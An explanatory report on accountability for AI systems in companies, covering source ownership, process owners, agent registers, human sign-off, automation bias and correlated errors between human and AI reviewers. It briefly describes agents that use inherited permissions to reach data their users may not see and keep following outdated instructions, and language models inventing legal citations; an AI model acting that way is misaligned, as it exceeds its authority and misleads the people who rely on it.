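A company can start by giving every source an owner, one named person who answers for a document or dataset and can correct or withdraw it. In the invoice example, the owner of the dispute rules would have replaced the old page when the deadline changed, and a clerk who spotted a mistake would have known whom to tell. The company can enforce ownership by excluding from the search any page whose owner is missing from the staff directory, which would have removed the old wiki page from the results when its author left.

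Page ownership takes staff time. If a company has 6,000 pages and an owner spends ten minutes on each one twice a year, the reviews take 2,000 hours a year, or one full-time job. The search will also lose some useful pages because nobody wants to own them. An owner who has misunderstood a rule will keep approving a page that states it incorrectly.

The company also needs one *source of record* for each fact, the source that prevails when others disagree. For a supplier's payment terms, this might be the signed contract, and other pages would link to it instead of repeating the terms. Departments have to agree on which source to use, and someone has to find and remove the copies. The company must also specify exactly which fact each source covers. In Robodebt, tax records were a reasonable source for annual income, but the scheme used them to establish fortnightly income, which they did not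 contain.

Relying on a single source also removes a warning, because an attentive reader who sees different deadlines on two pages has a reason to ask about them. When every page draws on the same record, a mistake in it becomes a common-cause error that appears on all of them without contradiction.

*Data lineage*, the record of where data came from and what happened to it along the way, makes some of these errors visible. It would show that the mistaken 14-day terms in the supplier's record came from a model's summary of a call, so the payment software could reject them until someone checked them against the contract. It would also link later 14-day payments to that entry, which would help the company trace the affected outputs after an error.

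Every program that copies or changes data has to pass the lineage record along. The record is broken when even one employee pastes a figure into a spreadsheet, and older data often has no lineage record. A complete record can also lead back to a source that was wrong from the beginning.

An expiry rule removes a source from the search after its review date unless the owner renews it. Experiments by Ahmed and colleagues support removing pages rather than only marking them with their age. The researchers also tested a milder measure, ranking newer documents higher. With accurate dates, this cut the share of overturned answers by 4.6 to 10 percentage points. The gain was small without dates, and wrong dates could push the outdated document to the top.

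Systems that record validity or versions explicitly have done better on their developers' own tests:

- *NuggetIndex* (2026) stores short facts with validity dates and a status such as active or contested. In a test built from Wikipedia's revision histories, 93.1% of the facts it retrieved were valid at the time of the question, 9.1 percentage points more than with an ordinary search. The share of answers containing inconsistent facts fell by 55%, to 7.2%.
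- *VersionRAG* (2025) keeps track of successive versions of a document. It answered 90% of questions about changing documents correctly, against 58% for ordinary retrieval.

Neither result includes the work of keeping such records accurate in a company where people forget to update them.

Expiry also leaves a gap between reviews. If a rule changes at a random moment and owners review pages every six months, the outdated page stays in use for three months on average. An assistant that answers 40 questions a day from it would give about 2,500 wrong answers in that time. Quarterly reviews would halve that number but require two full-time reviewers instead of one. It would take less work for whoever changes a rule to notify the page's owner the same day, but this works only if the person changing the rule knows the page exists.

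Some records should never expire automatically. The Robodebt Royal Commission recommended that Services Australia remove any feature that lets a marker of a person's vulnerability lapse by itself, and that staff contact the person before removing a marker. An assistant can reply that it found no answer when a wiki page has expired, but when a warning expires, the system continues as if there were no danger. Automatic expiry therefore suits information that a system needs before it can act, but is dangerous for information that should make it stop.

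The earliest checks happen when data is entered. Software can reject a payment term of 3,000 days, require a link to the contract, or hold a new page that contradicts an existing one until the owner of the rule decides between them. Holding the page would have caught the two dispute deadlines on the day procurement published it. Entry checks also delay correct changes, and if the delay is long, staff will keep their own lists elsewhere. They miss plausible mistakes, such as 14 days instead of 30, unless someone compares the entry with the contract. In Robodebt, a check on the incoming tax data would have found nothing wrong. Officials would have had to test the averaging itself, for example by comparing a few hundred calculated debts with payslips before sending any letters.

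A current page that is wrong can pass all of these controls. Suppose procurement misreads the new policy and publishes a dispute deadline of 90 days instead of 60. The page has an owner, a recent review date and a complete history, and it is the source of record. Once the company removes the old page, no other page contradicts the new one. The company learns of the error when a supplier rejects a dispute on day 75, or when someone compares the page with the policy itself.

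## Process ownership

When the supplier rejects that dispute on day 75, procurement can correct its page. The process owner, who is responsible for how the company handles disputed invoices, decides whether the assistant keeps answering questions in the meantime and who contacts the clerks who have already received wrong answers. The process owner has to make these decisions because the page's owner has no authority over the assistant and the engineers who run it aren't responsible for disputes.

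### What the owner decides

The owner makes most decisions before anything goes wrong. The head of accounts payable, for example, has to define the purpose of software that matches and pays invoices, so that a tool approved for matching invoices doesn't start choosing which suppliers to pay early. The owner also decides which records the software may rely on for which facts, and who may edit its instructions, switch to a new model or add a data source.

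The owner also has to set an acceptable level of error, and an accuracy target is not enough. If the owner will accept at most 25 wrong payments from a fault that causes 50 an hour, someone has to notice and stop it within half an hour. If a fault affects all 5,000 invoices processed each hour, it causes 25 errors in 18 seconds, and only an automatic stop is quick enough.

Finally, the owner writes down the conditions for stopping the system, such as two suppliers reporting the same mistake on the same day. Agreeing on these in advance avoids an argument when the payment run is due and nobody is yet sure anything is wrong.

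### Model, data and process

A company can have an owner for the model and an owner for the data but nobody who owns the process. The model's owner is responsible for which version of the software runs, how accurately it reads an invoice, and whether it stays online. The data's owner is responsible for the supplier records or the tax table. The process owner is responsible for making sure the right supplier gets the right amount on time. Payments can go wrong even when the model and the data are both in order.

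Suppose a country raises its sales tax for goods delivered from 1 July. The tax table has the new rate and the correct start date, and the model reads every invoice accurately. But the software looks up the rate by the date it processes the invoice, so it applies the new rate to June deliveries processed in July. This error affects 60 invoices a day.

A supplier complains on the third day. The model team confirms that the software read the invoice correctly and closes the complaint. The tax team checks its table against the law, finds no mistake and closes the complaint again. The finance director hears about it at the end of the tenth working day, when 600 invoices are wrong. A process owner who held invoices from that country at the end of the third day, before knowing the cause, would have kept the number to 180. Robodebt's averaging of annual income was a similar fault.

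*Before you roll out more AI, answer this*, a TechRadar article by a Zapier executive, says that ownership often goes by default to whoever launched the pilot or manages the tool. It recommends assigning ownership according to the decision the AI affects, with a business owner for the outcome and a technical owner for the system. In its example, the head of sales owns the revenue, while a sales operations leader owns both the performance and the data quality of the AI that ranks sales opportunities. Having one person own both performance and data quality may suit a small system, but a supplier database usually serves many systems and needs its own owner. Zapier sells automation software, and the article contains no evidence that companies organised this way make fewer errors.

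### Assigning an owner

The company starts by mapping the process, from the event that triggers it to the last place its results go. For invoices, the map continues past the bank transfer to the supplier's record, the cash forecast and any report that reuses the figures, since someone will have to correct all of them after an error. The map should also include unofficial steps, such as the spreadsheet one clerk uses to fix invoices in unusual currencies.

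The company then names one person. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, insist on a person who can explain the decision afterwards, not a committee, a department or a job title. Their proposals are mainly for AI laboratories, but they also address companies that use AI. Some psychology supports them, because people tend to feel less responsible for a task they share. Cummings (2006), in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, suggests that a computer can become another member of the group, so people shift responsibility onto it too. She presents this as likely but not proven.

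The best process owner is usually the manager whose results suffer when the process fails and who controls the staff that would do the work by hand if the AI were switched off. A clerk would hear about a fault immediately but have no authority to act on it, and a director several levels up may not hear about it for days.

The owner also needs a stop control that works without a request to the IT department, a deputy with the same authority at night and on holidays, and a manual way to make urgent payments. Rosenbacke and colleagues regard a stop that nobody has used or tested as "a claim, not a fact". The owner can easily test the control on a quiet morning by halting the software and having staff count the invoices that still get through. At 5,000 invoices an hour, a stop that takes six minutes lets through another 500, and after a common-cause fault all 500 could be wrong.

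A false alarm that halts the process for an hour delays 5,000 invoices, so an owner who expects a reprimand for each one will wait for more proof before halting it. Rosenbacke and colleagues point to the "andon cord" in Toyota's factories, which any worker may pull to stop the line without being punished.

When the owner changes jobs, the company needs a handover record that lists the system's purpose and limits, data sources, permissions, known faults and any instructions that agents are still carrying out. The successor signs and dates the record to accept ownership. If there is no successor, the departing owner's manager takes over or the system stops. The personnel department can enforce this by refusing to close a departing employee's file while that person still owns a system.

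Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that agents make a missed handover more serious, because they keep following an instruction after the person who gave it has moved on. An agent told in March to pay a struggling supplier within three days will still pay it that quickly in November, even if the supplier has recovered and nobody remembers the reason.

### Registers of agents

A company with thousands of agents can't hand over what it has never listed. Almost all the specialists whom Elsayed and Jones interviewed wanted an inventory that shows which agents exist, who owns them, where they run and whether they are active. The specialists also wanted an "agent card" for each one, comparable to a nutrition label, with its expected behaviour, its connections to other systems and how far it may act alone. An entry for an invoice agent might look like this:

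| Field | Example entry | Problem it helps to prevent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Named owner | Head of accounts payable, with a deputy | Complaints that nobody acts on |
| Purpose | Match invoices under £500 with orders | Gradual expansion into other work |
| Permissions | Read invoices and orders, propose payments | A faulty instruction that changes bank details |
| Connections | Order database, payment scheduling agent | Errors that staff cannot trace onwards |
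| Expiry date | 31 March, or the day the owner leaves | An agent that outlives its purpose |

The permissions field addresses a problem that Elsayed and Jones call permission inheritance. Agents often run with all the access of the person who created them. A healthcare specialist explained that a colleague who isn't allowed to see patient data could get it through an agent built by someone who is. In accounts payable, a junior clerk could use a senior officer's agent to both create a supplier and pay it, although company rules forbid anyone to do both. The card would therefore include evidence of "least privilege", meaning the agent has only the access its task requires.

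Elsayed and Jones don't include an expiry date. In *Who Governs the Machine?*, Kurtz and Krawiecka (2026) propose a stricter rule for access, where the agent receives each permission when a task needs it and loses it when the task ends. This would limit the damage from a forgotten agent, but it would interrupt legitimate work if the software revoked a permission before the task was over.

These are proposals, and nobody appears to have measured whether registers reduce errors or help companies stop them sooner. Elsayed and Jones produced a prototype card and surveyed executives about what they considered important. About 80% rated automatic blocks on agents that break policy as critical or highly critical, which shows demand for such controls but not their effect.

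Keeping registers accurate by hand also takes a lot of work. Kurtz and Krawiecka report that machine identities, which include agents, service accounts and the keys that programs use to log in, outnumber human ones in companies by more than 80 to 1. At that ratio, a company with 1,000 employees would have 80,000 of them, and spending ten minutes a year on each would take more than six full-time jobs. Elsayed and Jones suggest generating the cards automatically from the systems that run the agents. That would capture an agent's permissions, but not whether the person listed as its owner knows it exists.

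Good figures on how many deployed systems have a named owner are hard to find. Kurtz and Krawiecka write that most organisations in 2026 can't say who is responsible when their AI systems cause harm, but they offer this as a general observation. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulate British finance, published related figures in November 2024 from a survey of nearly 120 financial firms. In it, 84% of firms reported having a person accountable for their AI framework, but one person can be accountable for a framework that covers hundreds of systems. Most firms listed three or more people or bodies as accountable for their uses of AI, and nearly half said they only partly understood the AI they used. Firms in less regulated industries may well do worse.

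### Whether accountability makes people check

Companies also hope that people who answer for a result will be more careful. Psychologists have tested the narrower idea that people check automated advice more thoroughly when they expect to justify what they did. The aim is to reduce *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on automated outputs and discount information that contradicts them. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the size of this bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and accountability.

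*Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes a task in which eighty students flew simulated flights. They tracked a target with a joystick, watched gauges and pressed buttons as they passed points on a map. Half had an automated aid that announced events and recommended actions. They knew that the aid could be wrong and that the instruments were always right.

On six of the 100 events, the aid gave no prompt. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.4 of these, compared with 0.2 for students without it. On six other events, the aid's recommendation conflicted with the instruments, and students followed the bad advice an average of 3.9 times. Even so, students with the aid responded correctly to about 89 events overall, compared with 84 for those without it. As with the 500 clerks and the invoice system, automation reduced the total number of errors but introduced new ones.

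In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick required participants in this kind of simulation to justify their strategies and results. Cummings reports that these participants missed fewer events, followed less bad advice and performed better overall. The benefit came from making people accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions.

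Professional pilots responded differently. In *Automation Bias*, a 1998 study by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, pilots flew flights with similar opportunities for error, and imposed accountability had no significant effect on their performance. Pilots who said they already felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors. That pattern came only from a later analysis of the same data, and careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable.

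In *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, Wilkins (2019) found only two published studies of accountability in work with automation. One was the 2000 experiment. The other was *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* (Shah and Bliss, 2017), in which 52 students used an automated decision aid to identify targets in a simulated combat task. Students whose aid was right 60% of the time made more errors than those whose aid was right 80% of the time, but this difference disappeared among students held accountable.

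In both studies a researcher was present as an authority figure, but few employees have one beside them all day. Wilkins therefore ran a simulation with 40 people and no authority figure, and told half of them to expect an interview afterwards. The two groups differed significantly in their scores and the resources they shared, but not on eight of the eleven measures. Wilkins also notes that nobody knows how long such effects last.

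Simply telling people they are responsible seems to do less. In *Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023), participants selected job applicants with the help of an AI dashboard that made mistakes. Participants who read that they were responsible for the decision did not check more than the control group, but those who read that the system could make errors did. People who checked more tended to choose better applicants.

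*When humans stop thinking* (Le and Kunz, 2026) reports the largest set of experiments with generative AI, but the results are less conclusive than its summary suggests. The six scenario experiments involved 1,370 people. In one, participants reviewed four AI-written posts for a clothes shop, two of which contained errors, such as opening hours of 24 hours a day. Some participants had to check everything and justify their decisions to a manager, while others only had to do a basic check. People who felt less accountable reported more complacency, and more complacent people accepted more of the posts with errors.

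But in the first three experiments, feeling accountable had no significant direct link with rejecting wrong output. The effect was only indirect, through participants' self-rated complacency. The main analyses also appear to use how accountable participants said they felt instead of the group they were assigned to, which weakens the evidence for cause and effect. In a later experiment on refund requests, low accountability was clearly linked with complacency only when the instructions were complicated and participants had several urgent tasks.

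Outside automation, *Misplaced Intuitions in Interventions to Reduce Attractiveness-Based Discrimination* tested accountability as a remedy for biased judgement in two much larger experiments, with about 1,000 people in one comparison and 740 in the other. It found effects on bias very close to zero in both. Delaying the judgement did not significantly reduce the bias either, but made people more accurate.

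A company should therefore expect little from merely writing process ownership into a job description. There is better evidence for having managers regularly ask staff how they reached particular decisions and tell them which errors the system tends to make. None of these experiments tested a process owner's power to halt a system and order repairs. That power reduces exposure to errors even if it makes nobody more attentive.

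### The UK Senior Managers regime

British financial law assigns this kind of ownership to individual senior managers. After the 2008 financial crisis, a parliamentary commission concluded that senior bankers had avoided responsibility by pointing to collective decisions. The Senior Managers and Certification Regime then took effect for banks in March 2016 and covered most other financial firms by December 2019. Each senior manager needs a regulator's approval and has a written statement of responsibilities. Larger firms also keep a map showing how those responsibilities fit together.

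If a firm breaks a rule, the regulators can act against the senior manager in charge of that area, but only if they can show that the manager failed to take reasonable steps to prevent the breach. Firms must also take reasonable steps to give a new senior manager the information the job requires.

The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the Bank of England's banking supervisor, has applied the regime to a technology failure. In April 2018, the British bank TSB moved its customers to an IT platform built by a sister company, and many of them lost access to their accounts. Five years later, the PRA fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for not taking reasonable steps to make sure the supplier was ready. A manager who relies on an AI supplier's assurances is in a similar position.

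Evidence on the regime's effects is mostly self-reported. In the PRA's 2020 evaluation, about 95% of the firms surveyed said the regime had improved individual behaviour, but they were answering their supervisor and the evaluation had no comparison group. Few senior managers have been fined, which could mean that the regime deters misconduct or that cases are hard to prove. Complying also takes firms time and money, and in July 2025 the Treasury and the regulators proposed simplifying the regime.

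### When the owner only takes the blame

Madeleine Clare Elish argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that a person with little control over an automated system can end up taking the blame when it fails. She compares the human operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, because the operator absorbs the blame and so protects the technology and the company behind it.

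Her description partly fits an accident in March 2018, when a self-driving Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber but charged the safety driver, who later pleaded guilty to endangerment. The driver had been looking at her phone, so she was partly to blame. But federal investigators also criticised Uber for doing too little about drivers' complacency with the automation, a problem she could not have fixed across the company.

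Naming one owner can also misdescribe how an error happened. The head of accounts payable can own a process without having caused a fault in a supplier's model. In 1980, the political theorist Dennis Thompson called it the "problem of many hands" when so many officials contribute to a decision that it is hard to say who is morally responsible for it. AI adds suppliers, data owners and engineers to the contributors. *The Concept of Accountability in AI Ethics and Governance* (Lechterman, 2021) attributes the resulting "accountability gap" to both the technology and the social setting in which people use it.

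Ownership can still be fair if owners are judged on what they could have done. Rosenbacke and colleagues say a decision owner needs authority, information, independence and time, and they would keep a record of everyone else who contributed evidence or objections. If that record can't lead to any correction or consequence, they write, "the name is decoration". Their proposed reviews would judge whether the owner disclosed the evidence and answered warnings in writing, so an owner could defend a reasonable decision that turned out badly. They compare judging owners by outcomes to judging a surgeon by his death rate, which he can keep low by refusing the sickest patients. A process owner punished for every AI error would have a similar reason to go back to 500 clerks, who would make twice as many errors, because the blame would be spread across 500 people.

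Time is the easiest of these conditions to check. A manager who owns 300 agents and spends 20 minutes a month on each needs 100 hours a month, well over half of a full-time job. If her employer allows her ten hours, she can review 30 agents and owns the other 270 in name only. She should be able to refuse ownership of those 270 in writing, and her manager would then have to find another owner, provide the time or switch the agents off.

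## Sign-off on individual outputs

A process owner who doesn't yet trust a system can require a named person to approve each output before the company uses it, as a department head already approves a £12,000 invoice. This can stop an error before it does harm, but only if the approver notices it.

### What a reviewer needs

Suppose an AI model proposes paying a supplier after 14 days, and a clerk has to approve the payment. She needs to see the contract to catch a wrong payment term. A screen that shows only the proposal gives her nothing to compare it with, and a link to the passage the model used isn't enough, because that passage may be outdated.

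The reviewer also needs time to find the clause, and she must be able to refuse to sign off without being worse off. Even a small disincentive matters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment with 2,784 people, who corrected fewer wrong AI suggestions when a correction took extra effort. A company creates the same problem if approval takes one click and rejection takes a ten-field form, or if it ranks reviewers by how many items they clear.

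Finally, someone has to tell her which of her decisions were wrong. If a supplier complains three weeks later and another team handles it, she will keep approving the same mistake.

The EU's AI Act will require some of this for high-risk systems. Under Article 14, providers must design these systems so that overseers can understand their limits, stay aware of automation bias, override an output and stop the system. Under Article 26, organisations that use the systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Neither article sets a minimum time per decision or requires anyone to tell reviewers how their decisions turned out.

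### Reviewer load

Before it launches a system, a company can calculate how much time reviewers will have for each output. If the system processes 600 invoices an hour and three people review them, each reviewer gets 200 an hour, or 18 seconds per invoice. If a proper check takes five minutes, a reviewer can do 12 an hour and the company needs 50 reviewers. If a clerk can process 10 invoices an hour by hand, 60 clerks could do all 600, so a system with full review would save only ten jobs, before counting the cost of the system.

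ProPublica reported in 2023 that the American health insurer Cigna used a system called PXDX that let its doctors reject claims on medical grounds without opening the patient's file. Software picked out the claims and doctors signed the denials in batches. According to company documents, they denied more than 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That comes to about 100 hours of doctors' time, compared with about 25,000 hours at five minutes per claim.

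Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It says PXDX is simple code-matching software that doesn't use AI and speeds up payment for routine procedures. It also says the review happens after treatment and so never prevents care, although a patient may still receive an unexpected bill. Patients sued the company in federal court in California in July 2023, arguing that a doctor who signs a batch hasn't made the individual medical decision their policies promise. In 2025, the judge let part of the case go ahead.

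Cigna's doctors probably also learned little about their mistakes, because customers rarely appeal. In 2021, customers of health insurers appealed only about 0.2% of 49 million denials, according to federal data cited by PBS. At that rate, 300,000 denials would lead to about 600 appeals. A congressional committee that questioned Cigna pointed to the company's Medicare Advantage plans, whose members appeal about a fifth of refusals to authorise a procedure. About 80% of those appeals succeed, ProPublica reported. People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so this doesn't mean that 80% of all denials were wrong.

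Individual outputs can also get less review without anyone planning it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling engineers' output with AI. The measure was the number of completed pull requests, which are proposed code changes that a colleague normally reviews before they are added to the codebase. The records covered 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. Pull requests grew to 3.1 times their early-2025 level while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so the load on each reviewer doubled.

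| Share of pull requests with | Before | By the end |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout. The extra work was mostly approving pull requests without a comment, and the number of these approvals roughly doubled.

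None of this produced a visible drop in quality. The share of changes that undid an earlier one fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature shortly after an AI-written change. One possible reason is that many of the earlier reviews had caught little. But He and colleagues warn that these measures miss undiscovered defects and hard-to-maintain code. They also warn that the company was an unusually favourable case because it had unlimited AI budgets and many new projects.

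### Automation bias with language models

Extra time doesn't guarantee a good check. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases and 75 minutes, or more than 12 minutes a case. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Half could consult ChatGPT-4o's unaltered recommendations, and the other half could consult recommendations to which the researchers had added errors in three of the six cases. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of the participants used the recommendations.

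Doctors who were offered the faulty recommendations scored 73% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85% for the others. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. The recommendations contained errors in only half of their cases, so the drop in scores on those cases was probably about twice as large.

Showing reviewers the sources can make a wrong answer more convincing. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, asked 46 physicians questions about skin disease. Each physician answered alone, then saw an AI system's answer with its citations and could revise their own. Accuracy rose from 71% to 83%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers but changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

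For sign-off, the cases that matter are those where the physician was right at first and the system was wrong. When none of the system's citations seemed to support its answer, physicians kept the right answer in 23 of 25 cases. When a citation did seem to support it, they kept the right answer in only 8 of 23. These numbers are small, and Chanda and colleagues didn't assign the convincing citations at random, so the questions with convincing citations may have been harder. Still, the result fits the earlier example of the old wiki page, where the clerk follows a working link and finds the wrong deadline confirmed.

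Experience only partly protects reviewers from accepting wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong rather than right, the share of correct ratings fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust and 12 of the remaining 40 wrong, which is a high error rate for a working product.

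Other studies report much smaller effects. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) describes a trial in which AI advice on lung tissue samples corrected 477 of 5,264 readings and made 32 less accurate. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists judged whether tumour cells made up more than a quarter of a sample. Wrong advice overturned a correct judgement in 38 of 560 assessments, and good advice corrected a wrong one in 29. Time pressure didn't make these reversals more frequent, but the resulting estimates were further from the truth.

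The figures differ partly because the studies count different things. The lung study's 0.6% is a share of all readings, most of which probably came with good advice, while the mammogram figures cover only wrong suggestions. A process owner needs a figure for all outputs to know whether the AI helps overall, and a figure for the wrong ones to know how many of its errors a sign-off would stop.

Adding an explanation to an AI's output doesn't reliably help the person checking it. *From model failure to system harm*, an article on AI in healthcare, cites a study of 457 clinicians in which biased AI advice lowered diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points and explanations marked on the images gave no significant protection. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a paper on AI models that audit code, summarises research showing that explanations can increase people's over-reliance on AI, but reduce it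 when checking the AI's answer is easier than working it out alone. For the clerk, that would mean showing the contract clause beside the proposed payment term instead of a paragraph on why the model chose 14 days.

### Errors that reviewers rarely see

Reviewers tend to miss more errors when errors are rare. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, 16% when a tenth did and 30% when one in a hundred did. In a 2013 study by Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, radiologists missed about 12% of cancers in a test where half of the mammograms showed cancer, but about 30% when the researchers mixed the same cases into ordinary screening work, where cancer is rare.

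Some of the laboratory effect came from people pressing the "nothing there" key too quickly. Fleck and Mitroff found in 2007 that the effect largely disappeared when participants could correct their last answer, but it persisted in later experiments with more complicated images.

If Wolfe's rates applied to office documents, a more accurate AI system would let fewer errors reach customers, but that number would fall by a smaller proportion than the system's total errors. At 600 outputs an hour, a system that gets 10% wrong makes 60 errors, and reviewers would miss about 10 of them. A system that gets 1% wrong makes six, and they would miss about two.

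### The second signature

Many organisations respond to missed errors by adding another approver, as Amazon reportedly did for changes to its most important systems. How much this helps depends on whether the two people miss the same errors.

Let *m* be the share of errors that each reviewer misses. If their misses are independent, the share that both miss is *m* × *m*. When each misses 20%, both miss 4%. More generally,

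both miss = m² + r × m(1 − m)

Here *r* is the correlation between the two reviewers' misses. It is 0 when one reviewer missing an error doesn't change the chance that the other misses it, and 1 when they miss exactly the same errors. The formula comes from scoring each error 1 if a reviewer misses it and 0 if they catch it. Each reviewer's scores have variance *m*(1 − *m*). Multiplying that by *r* gives the covariance of the two sets of scores, which is the amount by which the rate at which both miss an error exceeds *m*².

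If each reviewer misses 20% of errors (*m* = 0.2) and the correlation between their misses is 0.5 (*r* = 0.5), both miss 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.16 = 0.12, or 12% of errors. Out of 100 errors, the first reviewer misses 20 and the second catches 8 of those, compared with 16 if their misses were independent. Misses become correlated when some errors are harder to spot than others, or when both reviewers check against the same outdated page.

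The calculation also assumes that each reviewer works as hard as they would alone. Cymek's *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) tested this with people who had to cross-check an automated system while doing other tasks. Those who shared the checking and expected to be evaluated only as a team made fewer checks and found 25% fewer failures than people working alone. Together, a pair did no better than one person. Psychologists call this reduced effort social loafing.

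If a reviewer who catches 80% of errors alone catches 25% fewer in a pair, that reviewer's rate falls to 60%, and *m* in the formula rises from 0.2 to 0.4. A correlation of only 0.17 is then enough to cancel the benefit of the second reviewer. At a correlation of 0.5, the pair misses 28% of errors, compared with 20% for one person working alone. But *Redundant Automation Monitoring* found that when participants expected feedback on their own performance, each did about as well as someone working alone, and the pairs detected more failures than individuals did.

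People may also check less carefully when a machine has checked first. In *Lean back or lean in?*, Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023) asked 42 students to look for defects in pictures of circuit boards. Some worked alone, while others received boards that a robot had apparently inspected and marked. The robot's marks were correct for three rounds, but in the fourth it missed five defects. Students working after the robot found an average of 3.3 of the five, against 4.2 for those working alone. They still looked at almost all of every board and rated their effort as high, so Cymek and colleagues suspect that they paid less attention to what they saw. A supervisor who watched them or checked how long each screen stayed open would have seen nothing wrong.

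A later experiment, reported in Cymek's *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (2024), had more favourable results. People searched noisy images, modelled on mammograms, for a rare letter. In the final round, people working alone found about 36% of the letters. Pairs whose second member saw the first's marks found 67%, slightly more than the 63% expected from two independent inspectors. Second inspectors spent significantly less time on each image than first inspectors, but not significantly less than people working alone. Hiding the first inspector's marks made little difference to the pairs' results. Cymek suggests that loafing is less of a risk when people have only one task, which is seldom the case in an accounts department.

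Hospitals have relied on double-checks for decades. Westbrook and colleagues observed nurses giving 5,140 doses of medicine in a children's hospital (*Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, 2021). The rules required a double-check for 3,563 of the doses. Nurses did some form of check for most of these, but only 36 checks (1%) were independent. In 92.5% of cases, one nurse gave the other information that could influence the answer, for instance by reading out the dose before the other had worked it out.

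Mandatory double-checking was not significantly associated with fewer or less serious errors. Errors were less likely when nurses double-checked voluntarily, although those nurses may be more careful anyway. Each check took an average of 6.4 minutes, or 107 hours per 1,000 doses.

*Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations* describes 29 errors that a double-check could have stopped, all of which reached the simulated patient. In 14 of them, the nurses checked the step that was wrong and didn't notice the error. *Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a review of the research, warns that a completed record doesn't necessarily mean an independent check took place. Article 14 of the AI Act generally requires two people to separately verify a match from remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd, before anyone acts on it.

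### AI reviewers

An AI reviewer can read all 600 outputs an hour. If it passes 36 of them to the three human reviewers, they have five minutes for each. The other 564 go out on the AI reviewer's approval alone, so the company needs to know whether that reviewer makes the same mistakes as the system it checks.

Evidence from scientific peer review suggests that *r* is higher for two AI reviewers than for an AI and a person. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed human and AI reviews of papers from the Nature family of journals. Two AI reviewers made the same criticism of the same part of a paper 20.9% of the time, compared with 3.4% for two humans and 5.1% for a human and an AI. Three AI reviewers together commented on 83% of the parts that a human panel did, but made only about 46% of the panel's criticisms. This evidence is indirect, because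 reviewers who notice the same things don't necessarily miss the same things.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that on one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. More accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies. Having a model from another supplier review outputs therefore helps less than it seems to.

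AI reviewers find things that people overlook. The scientists judged that 82% of the points raised only by the AI reviewers were correct. A large AI conference, AAAI-26, also tried AI reviews, and *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports that 54% of survey respondents found them useful and 20% did not. But 49% agreed that the AI had overlooked points a human reviewer would probably have caught, and 14% disagreed.

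Common-cause errors, which affect both the assistant and the AI reviewer, are the hardest to catch. If the reviewer searches the same wiki as the assistant and finds the old 30-day dispute deadline, it will approve every answer that gives that deadline. Giving the reviewer the source of record removes the shared cause. For some checks, such as comparing a payment term with a database of contracts, a simple program is better still because it doesn't misread text in the ways a language model does.

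A company can also use AI to direct people's attention instead of replacing their approval. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, repeated their earlier design with 72 doctors and ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three of six cases. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and, for each case, a traffic light based on the average rating from three models of different families. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest (uncertainty range 1.4 to 13.9). The trial doesn't separate the effects of the accuracy figure and the traffic light. A green light on an error that all three models miss could also make doctors check less.

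### Signatures on invented citations

Court filings show that a signature by itself does not reliably prevent AI errors. Under Rule 11 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, whoever signs a filing certifies, after reasonable inquiry, that its legal arguments have a basis in law. Lawyers keep signing filings that cite cases a language model invented, even though the signer is clearly accountable and can look up a cited case in a minute or two.

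The French lawyer Damien Charlotin keeps a public database of such decisions. The Decoder's *Lawyers submitted AI-generated fake legal content* put its total at 129 cases in 2025. Vaquill (2026), a legal software vendor, put it at 2,184 by 10 October 2026, with 1,492 of them in the United States. According to *AI Hallucination Cases*, Charlotin generally includes a case only if a court found or implied that a party had relied on invented material, so the database leaves out fabrications that nobody noticed. Some of the growth must come from wider use of AI and more alert judges. Because nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepare with AI, the database can't show how often signatures prevent errors.

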